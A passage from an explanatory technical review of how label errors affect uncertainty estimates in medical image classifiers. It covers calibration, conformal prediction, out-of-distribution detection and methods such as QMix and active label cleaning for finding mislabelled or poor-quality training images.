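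The networks had probably not memorised many of the flipped labels, because Mehrtens and colleagues flipped labels only in the training set and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the unflipped validation set. A hospital with label errors in both sets might get worse results.

Border flips lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 6 points in all eight variants, compared with the set that had the same tiles but no flips. But overall accuracy rose in all eight, and ECE fell in six. All these flips changed tumour labels to non-tumour, so the networks probably learned to miss more tumour at the borders. Since most tiles contain no tumour, a developer looking only at accuracy and ECE would have thought the flips had improved the classifier.

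The eight variants differed much more in accuracy than in calibration.

| Method | Accuracy, uniform flips (%) | Balanced accuracy, uniform flips (%) | Balanced accuracy, border flips (%) | ECE, uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.6 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 0.268 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.6 | 83.3 | 78.8 | 0.270 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.6 | 80.7 | 77.9 | 0.263 |
| Dropout ensemble | 95.6 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 0.264 |
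| Test-time augmentation | 94.8 | 82.9 | 80.5 | 0.271 |
| Augmentation ensemble | 95.0 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 0.272 |
| Variational inference | 93.0 | 80.1 | 79.2 | 0.277 |
| Variational ensemble | 93.2 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 0.277 |

Mehrtens and colleagues conclude that ensembles and test-time augmentation were the most robust to label noise, and dropout and variational inference the least. The evidence against variational inference is fairly strong under uniform label flips. The case for test-time augmentation is weaker, because it already had higher balanced accuracy than the single network on the original labels (86.9% against 82.9%) and lost that lead under uniform flips. The in-distribution test set also had only two slides from each of three clinics, so small differences between methods may not hold elsewhere.

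No method protected calibration, as expected from the derivation. If every network in an ensemble gives a clear tumour tile a probability of about 0.75, their average is also about 0.75.

Mehrtens and colleagues tested rejection on new scanners but not after training on noisy labels. On the new scanners, every alternative had a better accuracy-rejection curve than the single network, and the variational ensemble had the best. On the familiar scanners, test-time augmentation was best, and variational inference did worse than the single network. Much of the gain came from rejecting the most uncertain 20% of tiles. The formula suggests that rejection still works as well when label errors are random, but rejection after training on wrong labels remains untested in this setting.

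### Unfamiliar images become harder to spot

Low confidence can also be a warning that an image is unlike anything in the training data, but only if confidence on familiar images is normally higher. Random label errors lower confidence on those familiar images.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 methods of detecting unfamiliar images on 396 classifiers of everyday photographs. They compared training on clean labels, on labels with real human errors, and on labels with artificial errors at the same rates. Even with 9% of labels wrong, the median AUC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images fell by more than 5%. For plain softmax confidence on small colour photographs, the best AUC was 0.913 with clean labels, 0.852 with real errors at this rate and 0.824 with uniform random errors.

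Most methods performed better with real label errors than with the same number of random ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that a network can't learn from random errors which images it should be less confident about, so its confidence falls on all familiar images. When errors are concentrated in certain classes or kinds of image, its confidence can stay high on the rest.

Softmax confidence was often no better than chance at separating misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Methods that compare a network's internal features with those of the training images did better, as they had in Leibig's test on retinal and everyday photographs. Ordinary noise-robust training may not solve the problem. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) found that simply combining it with existing detectors was not enough, and proposed a joint method that worked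 better.

### Calibrating against wrong labels

Temperature scaling needs a labelled validation set. If that set has label errors too, the correction can do more harm than good.

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, shows why. The earlier formula for accuracy measured against wrong labels also applies to each group of predictions with similar confidence. With k classes and a true accuracy of A, it becomes:

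measured accuracy = (1 − ε)A + (1 − A)ε/(k − 1)

Suppose a network is 95% confident and 95% accurate on a group of images in nine classes. With 20% of the validation labels wrong, its measured accuracy is 76%. Temperature scaling would then lower its confidence towards 76%, making a well-calibrated network underconfident by 19 percentage points. A developer who knows the noise rate can solve the equation for A and calibrate against A instead.

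Penso first tested this on networks trained with clean labels, adding label errors only to the validation set. The table gives results for one network, ResNet-50, using adaptive ECE, a version of ECE that puts the same number of images in each group.

| Images | Before scaling | Scaled with 20% wrong labels | Same labels, corrected for noise | Scaled with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.046 | 0.118 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
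| Skin lesions | 0.035 | 0.188 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Bowel tissue | 0.115 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.022 |

Uncorrected scaling made calibration worse on all three datasets. The correction did almost as well as clean labels, but it had the advantage of using the exact noise rate.

Penso then put errors in both the training and validation labels and estimated the noise during training. The method multiplies the network's probabilities by an estimated transition matrix before comparing them with the labels, and omits the matrix during diagnosis. Because the matrix accounts for the label errors, the network can learn probabilities less distorted by them, which can undo the shrinkage.

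On bowel tissue with 20% label noise, accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 85.3% with clean labels. Adaptive ECE before scaling was 0.034, so this kind of training avoided most of the underconfidence that uniform noise would otherwise cause. Ordinary scaling on the noisy validation labels raised the ECE to 0.123, while Penso's corrected scaling lowered it to 0.026.

The correction failed on the full chest X-ray collection, where more than 60% of images had the label "no finding". At only 5% label noise, adaptive ECE was 0.128 with the corrected scaling and 0.059 with ordinary scaling. Penso attributes this to the lack of a reliable way to estimate the transition matrix when class sizes are so unequal. Many hospital collections are similarly unbalanced.

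Penso's formula also assumes that label errors depend only on the true class. Suppose instead that in a two-class validation set, 5% of clear images and 40% of blurred ones are mislabelled, and the developer corrects for an overall rate of 20%. If true accuracy on the clear images is 98%, the corrected estimate is 122%, which Penso's method would cap at 100%. If true accuracy on the blurred images is 70%, the corrected estimate is only 57%. The correction would make the network overconfident on clear images and underconfident on blurred ones.

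### Prediction sets grow, or leave out rare diseases

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible diagnoses, such as "mild or moderate". It uses labelled calibration images to choose a threshold so that the set contains the right answer for, say, 90% of patients. In a common version, each calibration image's score is one minus the probability that the network gave its recorded label. The threshold is the score that 90% of these images fall below, and the set for a new image includes every diagnosis with a score under it.

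Wrong labels tend to get high scores, so they raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. If 20% of the calibration labels are wrong, sets that cover 90% of the recorded labels must cover at least half of the wrong ones. Even for a perfect classifier with nine classes, random errors would increase the average set from one diagnosis to about five. The sets would contain the right answer but be of little use to a doctor.

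Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, argue that conformal prediction is usually safe for this reason. They calibrated a classifier of everyday photographs using one person's labels, which differed from the majority view of about 50 people on 5% of images. The prediction sets became larger, and the share that contained the majority label rose from 90% to about 93%.

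They found an exception in a simulation with ten classes and 5% of labels wrong, where coverage fell below its target when the errors turned rare classes into the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues describe such noise as "not uncommon in medical applications", where annotators may label a rare abnormal case as normal. The retinal graders' missed cases fit that description. The coverage target is also an average over all patients, so prediction sets that always omit a disease affecting 5% of them can still be right for the other 95%.

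Newer methods are designed to keep the prediction sets small. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, estimate what each score would have been with a correct label. They obtained much smaller sets than earlier methods on medical images while maintaining coverage. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) estimates the threshold that clean labels would give, and its method outperformed earlier ones on medical and everyday images.

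Penso's thesis gives the calculation behind this threshold for errors drawn at random from all the classes:

true coverage = (coverage of recorded labels − ε × coverage of random labels) / (1 − ε)

The formal guarantee is loose for small calibration sets. With 1,000 images and 20% label noise, it allows true coverage to fall about seven percentage points below the estimate, at 95% certainty. Penso found that actual coverage reached the target without adding a margin for this possible shortfall. The method still needs a good estimate of the label noise.

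### Could a hospital notice?

The best clue to random label errors would be a ceiling on confidence. If a two-class network's confidence never exceeds about 0.8, even on photographs that any doctor could read, such errors are a plausible cause. But label smoothing, in which developers deliberately replace a 100% label with, for example, a 90% one, can produce the same result. Strong measures against overfitting can also lower confidence.

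Comparing entropy over time would be more informative. Suppose a hospital adds a new batch of labelled images, retrains the same network, and finds that entropy rises on a fixed set of old photographs. The photographs have not changed, so the cause must lie in training. It could be wrong labels, poor images or unusually difficult cases in the new batch.

A network can still be highly confident when it has memorised label errors or learned a consistent labelling mistake. If graders label 90% of blurred, diseased eyes as healthy, a network that learns this pattern will classify such eyes as healthy with at least 90% confidence.

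A validation set with the same random errors would not help much either. The table shows three networks on perfectly clear images in two classes, with 20% of the recorded labels wrong.

| Network | Average confidence (%) | Agreement with noisy validation labels (%) | Agreement with clean validation labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean labels | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Learned the noisy label frequencies | 80 | 80 | 100 |
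| Memorised the noisy labels | 100 | 68 | 80 |

When calibration is measured against the noisy labels, the network that learned the noisy label frequencies looks perfectly calibrated, and the ideal network looks overconfident by 20 points. Against clean labels, the ideal network is well calibrated, the network that learned the noisy frequencies is underconfident, and the network that memorised the training labels is overconfident.

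The clean set can be fairly small if the noise rate is high. With 200 checked images, an accuracy near 95% has a margin of error of about three points, so a gap of 20 points would be obvious. A noise rate of 5% produces a gap of at most five points, and detecting it would take 500 images or more. If the checked images are a random sample of the collection, comparing their new labels with the old ones also gives a direct estimate of the noise rate ε.

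For two classes with random errors, the hospital can then recover the true probability from the output:

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The formula restores an output of 0.794 to 0.99. Temperature scaling on clean labels is simpler but cannot reverse the shrinkage exactly, because different outputs need different temperatures. Restoring 0.794 to 0.99 takes a temperature of 0.29, while restoring 0.62 to 0.70 takes 0.58. However, the formula magnifies errors in q, by two thirds at a noise rate of 20%.

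Clean labels are most valuable when errors follow a pattern, because they can reveal missed disease that the network's confidence does not. A random sample may contain too few diseased cases to show this. If 5% of patients have the disease, 200 images will include only about ten cases, and a network that misses one case in five could find all ten by chance. To measure sensitivity, the hospital should check extra diseased cases, identified without relying on the original labels, such as through later hospital diagnoses.

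## Can uncertainty find the bad images and labels in a training set?

A hospital that cannot check every label can use a trained classifier to choose which ones to check. A confident prediction that contradicts the recorded label suggests that the label is wrong, while an uncertain prediction suggests that the image is hard to classify or of poor quality. In tests with random label errors, most of the images these methods flag are mislabelled, but the methods can miss many errors. They are weakest on poor-quality images whose wrong labels look plausible. Discarding every uncertain image can remove examples of rare or severe disease from the training set.

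### Combining loss and entropy

The loss for a training image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label, so it is large when the prediction and the label conflict. Entropy measures the uncertainty of the prediction, regardless of the label. The table gives both for five hypothetical photographs in a two-class task.

| Photograph | Recorded label | Predicted chance of disease | Loss | Entropy (nats) | Likely interpretation |
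|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, diseased | Diseased | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.13 | Correct label |
| Clear, healthy | Diseased | 0.03 | 3.51 | 0.13 | Wrong label |
| Blurred, diseased | Diseased | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.69 | Hard or poor image |
| Clear, rare disease | Diseased | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | Wrong label |
| Blurred, diseased | Healthy | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | Correct label |

The last two interpretations are wrong. In the fourth row, the network has not learned to recognise the rare disease, so it contradicts a correct label. In the fifth, blur has hidden the lesion from both the reader and the network, so they agree on the wrong label.

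It also matters when in training the uncertainty is measured, because a network that has memorised a wrong label gives it a probability close to 1, and loss and entropy both fall almost to zero. Researchers therefore use predictions from early in training, combine evidence from many epochs, or test the network on images held out of its training. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) follows each image's loss through training and proposes that senior physicians review the suspect images. Its test set was 10,788 retinal photographs with 648 labels (6%) deliberately flipped.

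Entropy alone is not enough to identify wrong labels. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two photographs of ordinary moles, one hard to classify but correctly labelled and the other mislabelled as melanoma. The network's entropy changed in almost the same way for both during training. They therefore count entropy as positive when the network's top prediction matches the label and negative when it does not, then sum the values over training.

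Suppose both moles have entropies of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 nats in three successive epochs. If the network's prediction differs from the mislabelled mole's label in every epoch, that mole's total is −4.0. If the prediction differs from the hard mole's label only in the first epoch, the hard mole's total is +1.0.

Li and colleagues choose a cut-off by moving some training images into a made-up class, where their labels are certainly wrong, and averaging the totals of these images. If real errors had similar totals, this cut-off would miss roughly half of them. They acknowledge that the rule is partly heuristic, but report better detection than earlier methods on several kinds of medical image.

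### Planted errors in tissue images

Rączkowska, Możejko and colleagues (2019), in *ARA*, used Monte Carlo dropout to look for wrong labels among 5,000 small images of bowel tissue in eight classes. They gave a chosen share of the training images random wrong labels, trained the network, and calculated each image's predictive entropy from 50 passes. They flagged an image if its entropy was among the lowest in its class and the network's prediction differed from its label. When 20% of labels were wrong, the entropy cutoff was the lowest 20% of the class.

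Rączkowska and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% when up to 1% of labels were wrong, and at least 88.8% at higher rates. Sensitivity normally means the share of all wrong labels that a method finds, but they divide by the number of flagged images. Their figure is therefore precision, the share of flagged images that are mislabelled. A pathologist who rechecked the flagged images would spend little time on correctly labelled ones, but the figure does not show how many wrong labels the method missed.

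Their specificity, the share of unflagged images with correct labels, has a similar problem. It drops below 80% when about 20% of labels are wrong, and a method that flagged nothing would score 80%. At the same noise rate, if 95% of flagged images were mislabelled and 82% of unflagged ones were correct, the method would have found only about one in eight of the errors. The rule probably causes many of the misses, because it flags only images whose entropy is among the lowest in their class.

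Random label errors are also easier to find than consistent ones. The network's test accuracy fell only slightly until more than 70% of labels were wrong, so it usually still predicted the right class when a label was wrong. A network that had learned a consistent labelling mistake would tend to predict the same wrong label.

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) found the same imbalance in confident learning, a common method that flags labels to which a network gives unusually low probability. On medical images, confident learning achieved high precision with a significant loss of recall (the share of errors found), particularly when label noise had already degraded the classifier.

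Rączkowska and colleagues look for wrong labels where entropy is low, but Li and colleagues found that entropy stays high on mislabelled images during training. The difference may depend on how strongly each network had begun to fit the wrong labels. Both methods also require the prediction to contradict the label, and this disagreement seems to be a more dependable sign of a wrong label than the entropy level.

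### Using uncertainty without the label

Some methods remove or down-weight uncertain images without comparing the prediction with the label. In *W2WNet*, Ponzio, Macii and colleagues (2021) train a dropout network on the whole training set, measure its uncertainty on every image from 100 passes, and divide the images into high- and low-uncertainty groups. They stop training when more than 99% of images have stayed in the same group for 40 epochs. They then discard the high-uncertainty group and train an ordinary network on the rest.

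They tested this on 19,644 tiles cut from 27 bowel slides. A program had given each tile the label of the larger region around it (cancer, precancerous growth or healthy tissue). A pathologist judged that 6,144 of the tiles mainly showed something else, such as fat, blood vessels or bare glass. The method found 55% of these unsuitable tiles in the training set, and classification accuracy was about 9% higher than for the same kind of network without cleaning.

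The number of good tiles lost is less clear. Ponzio and colleagues added blurred, cropped and mislabelled copies to collections of everyday photographs, and the method discarded up to 17% of the good images. At that rate, removing 55% of the unsuitable bowel tiles would also remove about 2,300 of the 13,500 good ones. The method also discarded 5% to 10% of the images in the original collections, before any copies were added. One reason is that it always divides the images into two groups, whether or not any are bad. Ponzio and colleagues found that the images it discarded from the original collections were ambiguous even to a human observer.

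Ju, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation*, distinguish disagreement between doctors from a plain error in a single label. They measure disagreement from the votes:

disagreement = 1 − Σ<sub>c</sub> v<sub>c</sub>²

Here v<sub>c</sub> is the share of doctors who chose diagnosis c. Two votes for mild retinopathy and one for moderate give 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 0.44. A one-to-one split and a three-to-three split both give 0.5, so Ju and colleagues also tried multiplying this score by the number of votes for the least popular choice. This helped on prostate tissue, where the pathologists often disagreed, but not on retinal photographs. The method leaves images with high disagreement out of the early stage of training.

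For the single label left after voting, they measure uncertainty with predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An image whose entropy is above a threshold gets a weight of one minus that entropy. One diseased eye wrongly labelled normal had an entropy of 0.73, which would reduce its weight to 0.27.

Giving high-entropy images less weight fails when the network confidently contradicts a label, because the image has low entropy and keeps its full weight. One photograph recorded as proliferative retinopathy had an uncertainty of only 0.29, although the doctors' majority vote put it in another disease category. Ju and colleagues also found that the measure was worse at detecting confusion between neighbouring retinopathy grades, which accounts for most grading errors.

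On skin photographs with 40% of labels wrong, the full method raised AUC from 0.783 to 0.810 at the best checkpoint and from 0.767 to 0.787 at the end of training. With 10% of labels wrong, it gave no gain at the end. On prostate tissue, its F1 score at the best checkpoint was higher than that of ordinary training on the majority vote (0.832 against 0.819), but its score at the end was slightly lower (0.794 against 0.800).

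### Choosing which labels to recheck

Sending suspect images to a doctor is safer than discarding them, but doctors' time is limited. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank images for review by a simple score:

priority = loss − entropy

A high loss suggests a wrong label. Subtracting entropy from the loss moves ambiguous images down the list, which is useful because several doctors may have to read them before a majority agrees. Suppose two photographs are both labelled "mild" and the network gives that grade a probability of 0.05. If it gives 0.94 to "none" and 0.01 to "moderate", the score is 2.74. If it splits the other 0.95 equally between "none" and "moderate", the score is 2.14, so a doctor's time is better spent on the first photograph.

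Bernhardt and colleagues tested their ranking on 26,684 chest X-rays labelled for signs of pneumonia. The labels were wrong for 12.6% of the images. Most of these errors came from software that extracted labels from the original reports, and the researchers added the rest at random. In a simulated review, choosing images by an ordinary network's ranking brought the labels to 90% correct with a third of the readings that random selection needed.

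Meeting that target meant correcting about 680 labels. If confirming a correct label takes one new reading and overturning a wrong one takes two, random selection would need about 6,100 readings and the ranking about 2,000. With the ranking, roughly half of the X-rays sent for review would be mislabelled, compared with one in eight under random selection. The ranking still made understandable mistakes. In one correctly labelled X-ray, the network confused lung nodules with pneumonia.

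Entropy contributed little on the X-rays, which Bernhardt and colleagues suspected was because there were only two classes. The formula supports this. With two classes and one recorded label of probability p, the score becomes:

priority = (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/p)

This score rises steadily as p falls below about 0.78, so X-rays whose labels contradict the network's predictions come first, in the same order as if they were ranked by loss alone.

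Mutual information was worse than this score at finding mislabelled images. On everyday photographs, choosing labels to recheck by mutual information raised the retrained network's accuracy from 64.1% to 68.3%, almost the same as the 68.4% achieved with this score, but it corrected far fewer labels. This is because it tends to select images near the border between classes, which are useful for training but often correctly labelled.

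The type of error also affected the ranking. On an evaluation set of everyday photographs with 40% of labels wrong, 97.5% of the images chosen for review were mislabelled when the errors were random, and 86.8% when they were instance-dependent. Before the review, the instance-dependent errors made the worse of two networks look better. Its measured accuracy was 46.5% and its true accuracy 65.8%, while the better network's were 45.9% and 69.9%. After reviewers rechecked 20% of the images, the better network led by 55.9% to 55.3%. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the evaluation labels first and spending the rest of the budget on the training set.

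### Poor images and wrong labels together

In *QMix*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2024) try to separate poor images from wrong labels while the network trains. They found that a network fits correctly labelled photographs first, then mislabelled photographs of poor quality, and finally clear photographs with wrong labels. Loss alone cannot separate the three groups, because the losses of the second group overlap with those of the other two.

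After ten epochs of ordinary training, QMix calculates the loss and entropy of every training image at each epoch. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model with three overlapping clusters to these values, which gives each image a probability of belonging to each cluster.

| Group | Loss | Entropy | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | Low | Low | QMix mostly keeps the label |
| Clear but mislabelled | High | Low | QMix replaces the label with the networks' average prediction |
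| Poor and mislabelled | Moderate | High | QMix mostly keeps the label, but reduces the image's weight to zero by the end of training |

QMix trains two networks at once, and each sorts the images for the other, which limits how much one network's mistakes build up. Another part of the loss treats poor images as a separate "ungradable" class and pushes their internal features away from those of gradable images. QMix computes entropy from ordinary softmax probabilities, so it does not need Bayesian sampling to measure uncertainty.

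The main experiment used DDR, a collection of retinal photographs with 6,260 correctly labelled training images and 1,151 poor-quality ones. Hou and colleagues gave some of the clear photographs random labels and used software to create more poor-quality photographs when needed. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa, multiplied by 100.

| Poor (%) | Clear but mislabelled (%) | Ordinary training, best / last | QMix, best / last | QMix without entropy, best / last |
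|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 88.3 / 76.1 | 90.1 / 88.2 | 89.2 / 87.9 |
| 15 | 50 | 81.4 / 39.7 | 87.9 / 86.3 | 85.3 / 80.6 |
| 15 | 80 | 72.4 / 15.9 | 81.2 / 75.9 | 74.6 / 47.3 |
| 45 | 20 | 86.7 / 69.4 | 89.2 / 87.1 | 88.4 / 86.4 |
| 75 | 20 | 87.1 / 60.7 | 88.5 / 87.2 | 88.0 / 84.9 |

Wrong labels on clear photographs did far more damage than poor photographs. With ordinary training, raising the share of clear mislabelled photographs from 20% to 80% reduced the last kappa from 76.1 to 15.9. Raising the share of poor photographs from 15% to 75% reduced it only to 60.7, and the best kappa hardly changed. This may be because memorising a blurred photograph has little effect on how a network classifies clear ones. The comparison may also understate the harm from poor photographs. If the software-made ones were added to the training set, the network still had as many good examples as before.

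The stated error rates are probably too high. Hou and colleagues describe the random labels as spread evenly over all five grades, so a fifth of them would be right by chance, and "80% mislabelled" would mean about 64% wrong. If every label were random, 80% would be wrong, so the training labels would still carry some information. This helps to explain why ordinary training still reached a kappa of 72.4 at its best checkpoint.

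Stopping ordinary training at the right time would remove much of QMix's advantage. With 50% of clear photographs mislabelled, QMix led ordinary training by 46.6 points at the last checkpoint but by only 6.5 at the best checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, it led the strongest rival method by 2.8 points with 50% mislabelled and by 6.2 with 80%. Hou and colleagues also adjusted QMix's settings to the noise ratio, which a hospital would not know in advance.

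When QMix sorted images by loss alone, without entropy, the last kappa was 0.3 points lower with 20% of clear photographs mislabelled, 5.7 lower with 50% and 28.6 lower with 80%. With 75% poor photographs, it was only 2.3 points lower. Entropy was meant to identify poor photographs, but it helped most when few photographs were poor and very many labels were wrong. It may have worked mainly by keeping doubtful images out of the "correctly labelled" group.

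Hou and colleagues also tested QMix on four datasets with naturally occurring faults. Two of these are EyeQ, the Kaggle photographs that Fu and colleagues graded for quality, and DRAC, which contains images of retinal blood vessels made with a form of OCT.

| Collection | Training images | Poor and mislabelled (%) | Ordinary training, best / last | QMix, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD | 2,698 | 25.8 | 72.0 / 51.3 | 80.8 / 78.4 |
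| DeepDRiD | 1,200 | 52.0 | 91.7 / 87.8 | 94.1 / 92.2 |
| EyeQ | 12,553 | 18.5 | 78.4 / 75.7 | 80.4 / 79.1 |
| DRAC | 611 | 7.5 | 82.5 / 74.1 | 84.1 / 81.7 |

QMix helped most on DRTiD, where 31.5% of the training photographs were clear but mislabelled. More than half of DeepDRiD's training photographs were of poor quality, yet the score from ordinary training fell only 3.9 points between the best and last checkpoints. This agrees with the DDR experiment, although the collections also differ in other ways. On the other three collections, at least one rival method matched or slightly beat QMix at the best or last checkpoint.

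### Losing rare and severe disease

The main objection to automatic cleaning is that rare or difficult disease can look like an error. A network has few examples of a rare disease to learn from, so its loss and entropy on those images tend to be high even when the labels are right. For example, co-teaching failed on two rare skin conditions in LNMBench.

Removing poor-quality images is also risky, because discarding every photograph that Fu and colleagues' experts rejected would remove more than half of the examples of proliferative retinopathy.

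Two experiments show a drawback to discarding suspect images. Ju and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on skin photographs. A loss function that concentrates on hard images gave an AUC of 0.801, but adding their uncertainty-based selection reduced this to 0.788. They attribute the drop to the removal of hard images with correct labels, and acknowledge that removing some of these from rare classes is unavoidable. Their full method, which also weights every image, reached 0.810.

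In the second experiment, Hou and colleagues changed QMix to ignore suspected poor photographs from the start. With 15% poor and 50% clear mislabelled photographs, the final kappa fell from 86.3 to 80.4. They attribute this to the suspect group containing some correctly labelled photographs early in training. With 75% poor photographs, ignoring the group made no difference, probably because most of the photographs in it really were poor.

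Correcting a label keeps the image but brings a different risk. In *Bayesian Statistics Guided Label Refurbishment Mechanism*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2021) record the diagnosis a network gives each image over several recent epochs. They replace the label in the training set if these diagnoses are consistent, calculating the new label from the same history and giving later epochs more weight. An image diagnosed as "none" nine times and "mild" once is a better candidate for a new label than one with an even split, because its diagnoses have an entropy of 0.33 nats rather than 0.69.

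A network that consistently mistakes a rare disease for a common one would then relabel the rare cases as common, which is worse than discarding them. Gao and colleagues tested the method on retinal OCT scans with 1,000 training images in each of four classes, so the test had no rare class in which this problem could appear. They also leave out images that have neither a low loss nor a consistent history, and these could include the most difficult cases.

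Review by a doctor who can recognise the rare disease avoids both problems. The ranking may even help, since correctly labelled rare cases would often be near the top of the list and get a second reading.

### When the wrong label fits the image

Most of these experiments add label errors at random, but a person who mislabels a blurred photograph usually chooses something that the blur makes plausible. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) tested such errors in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They degraded small everyday photographs with blur, noise and other faults, ran four trained classifiers on them, and labelled each photograph with the prediction of one classifier, chosen at random each time.

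They then trained networks on the degraded photographs with these labels. For comparison, they used an existing benchmark in which unreliable classifiers had labelled clean photographs. The table gives accuracy on a clean test set.

| Source of wrong labels | Wrong labels (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Co-teaching (%) | DivideMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable classifiers, clean photographs | 48 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
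| Gaussian noise | 49 | 61.3 | 44.7 | 47.0 |
| Low contrast | 47 | 51.4 | 22.1 | 22.3 |
| Pixelation | 58 | 49.5 | 26.6 | 36.4 |
| Glass blur | 65 | 47.8 | 20.5 | 32.1 |

Co-teaching and DivideMix rely on wrong labels being harder to fit than right ones. In the degraded photographs, many wrong labels matched the visible features, so their losses were small. The methods could therefore keep mislabelled photographs and reject correctly labelled ones. With 10% to 20% of labels wrong, the results were similar to those of the older benchmark, and Co-teaching performed slightly better than ordinary training.

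The match between label and image only partly explains this. When Islam and colleagues paired the labels from the Gaussian noise test with the original clean photographs, Co-teaching did no better, at 44.9%. The faults had also concentrated the wrong labels in a few classes. Gaussian noise raised the share of photographs labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of photographs with that label showed frogs. The match seems to matter more for low contrast, since Co-teaching reached 42.8% with clean photographs and 22.1% with degraded ones.

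In retinal screening, blur hides small lesions, so diseased eyes could be wrongly labelled "no retinopathy" in the same way. Adding entropy would help only if the network were unsure about the blurred photographs, but the evidence on degraded images shows that it may be confidently wrong. Neither study settles this, because the planted errors in the QMix experiment were random and Islam and colleagues tested no method that used entropy. Islam and colleagues also included no medical images in their training tests, and their labellers were classifiers, which may make different mistakes from doctors.

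### Training on the readers' disagreement

Some images have no clearly right label. Kucerenko, Buddenkotte and colleagues (2024) studied DAT-SPECT, a type of brain scan that helps to diagnose Parkinson's disease, in *Incorporating label uncertainty during the training of convolutional neural networks improves performance*. Even experts find 5% to 10% of these scans inconclusive. Kucerenko and colleagues argue that removing inconclusive scans from training leaves a classifier unprepared for similar ones in the clinic.

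Three readers independently classified 1,740 scans as normal or reduced, and disagreed on 83 of them (4.8%). The researchers trained one set of networks on the majority vote, a second on one reader's vote chosen at random in each epoch, and a third on the average vote. If one reader in three called a scan reduced, the target for the third set was 1/3. Random votes lead to the same target over time, because this average loss is lowest when the predicted probability q is 1/3:

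average loss = −(1/3) ln q − (2/3) ln(1 − q)

They then treated scans with outputs near 0.5 as inconclusive and measured balanced accuracy on the rest.

| Training label | Balanced accuracy, all scans (%) | Scans set aside to reach 98% on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 97.0 | 2.8 |
| Random vote | 97.3 | 1.9 |
| Average vote | 97.5 | 1.2 |

Networks trained on the readers' majority vote gave almost every scan an output close to 0 or 1. Setting aside 5% of scans as inconclusive required an output range of 0.04 to 0.99 on average, compared with 0.24 to 0.87 for networks trained on the average vote. Training on the average vote, which preserves the readers' disagreement, therefore made the outputs a more useful measure of uncertainty.

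The absolute differences are small. Each test set contained about 348 patients, so 2.8% is about ten patients and 1.2% is about four. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. Across a range of shares set aside as inconclusive, the average vote did significantly better than the majority vote only on an outside collection of 645 scans. The average-vote networks also used a different loss function, which may account for part of their advantage, but the random-vote networks used the same loss function as the majority-vote networks.

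This kind of training requires at least two careful, independent readings of every image. A DAT-SPECT scan takes seconds to read, but Kucerenko and colleagues acknowledge that the extra readings may be impractical for images that take much longer.
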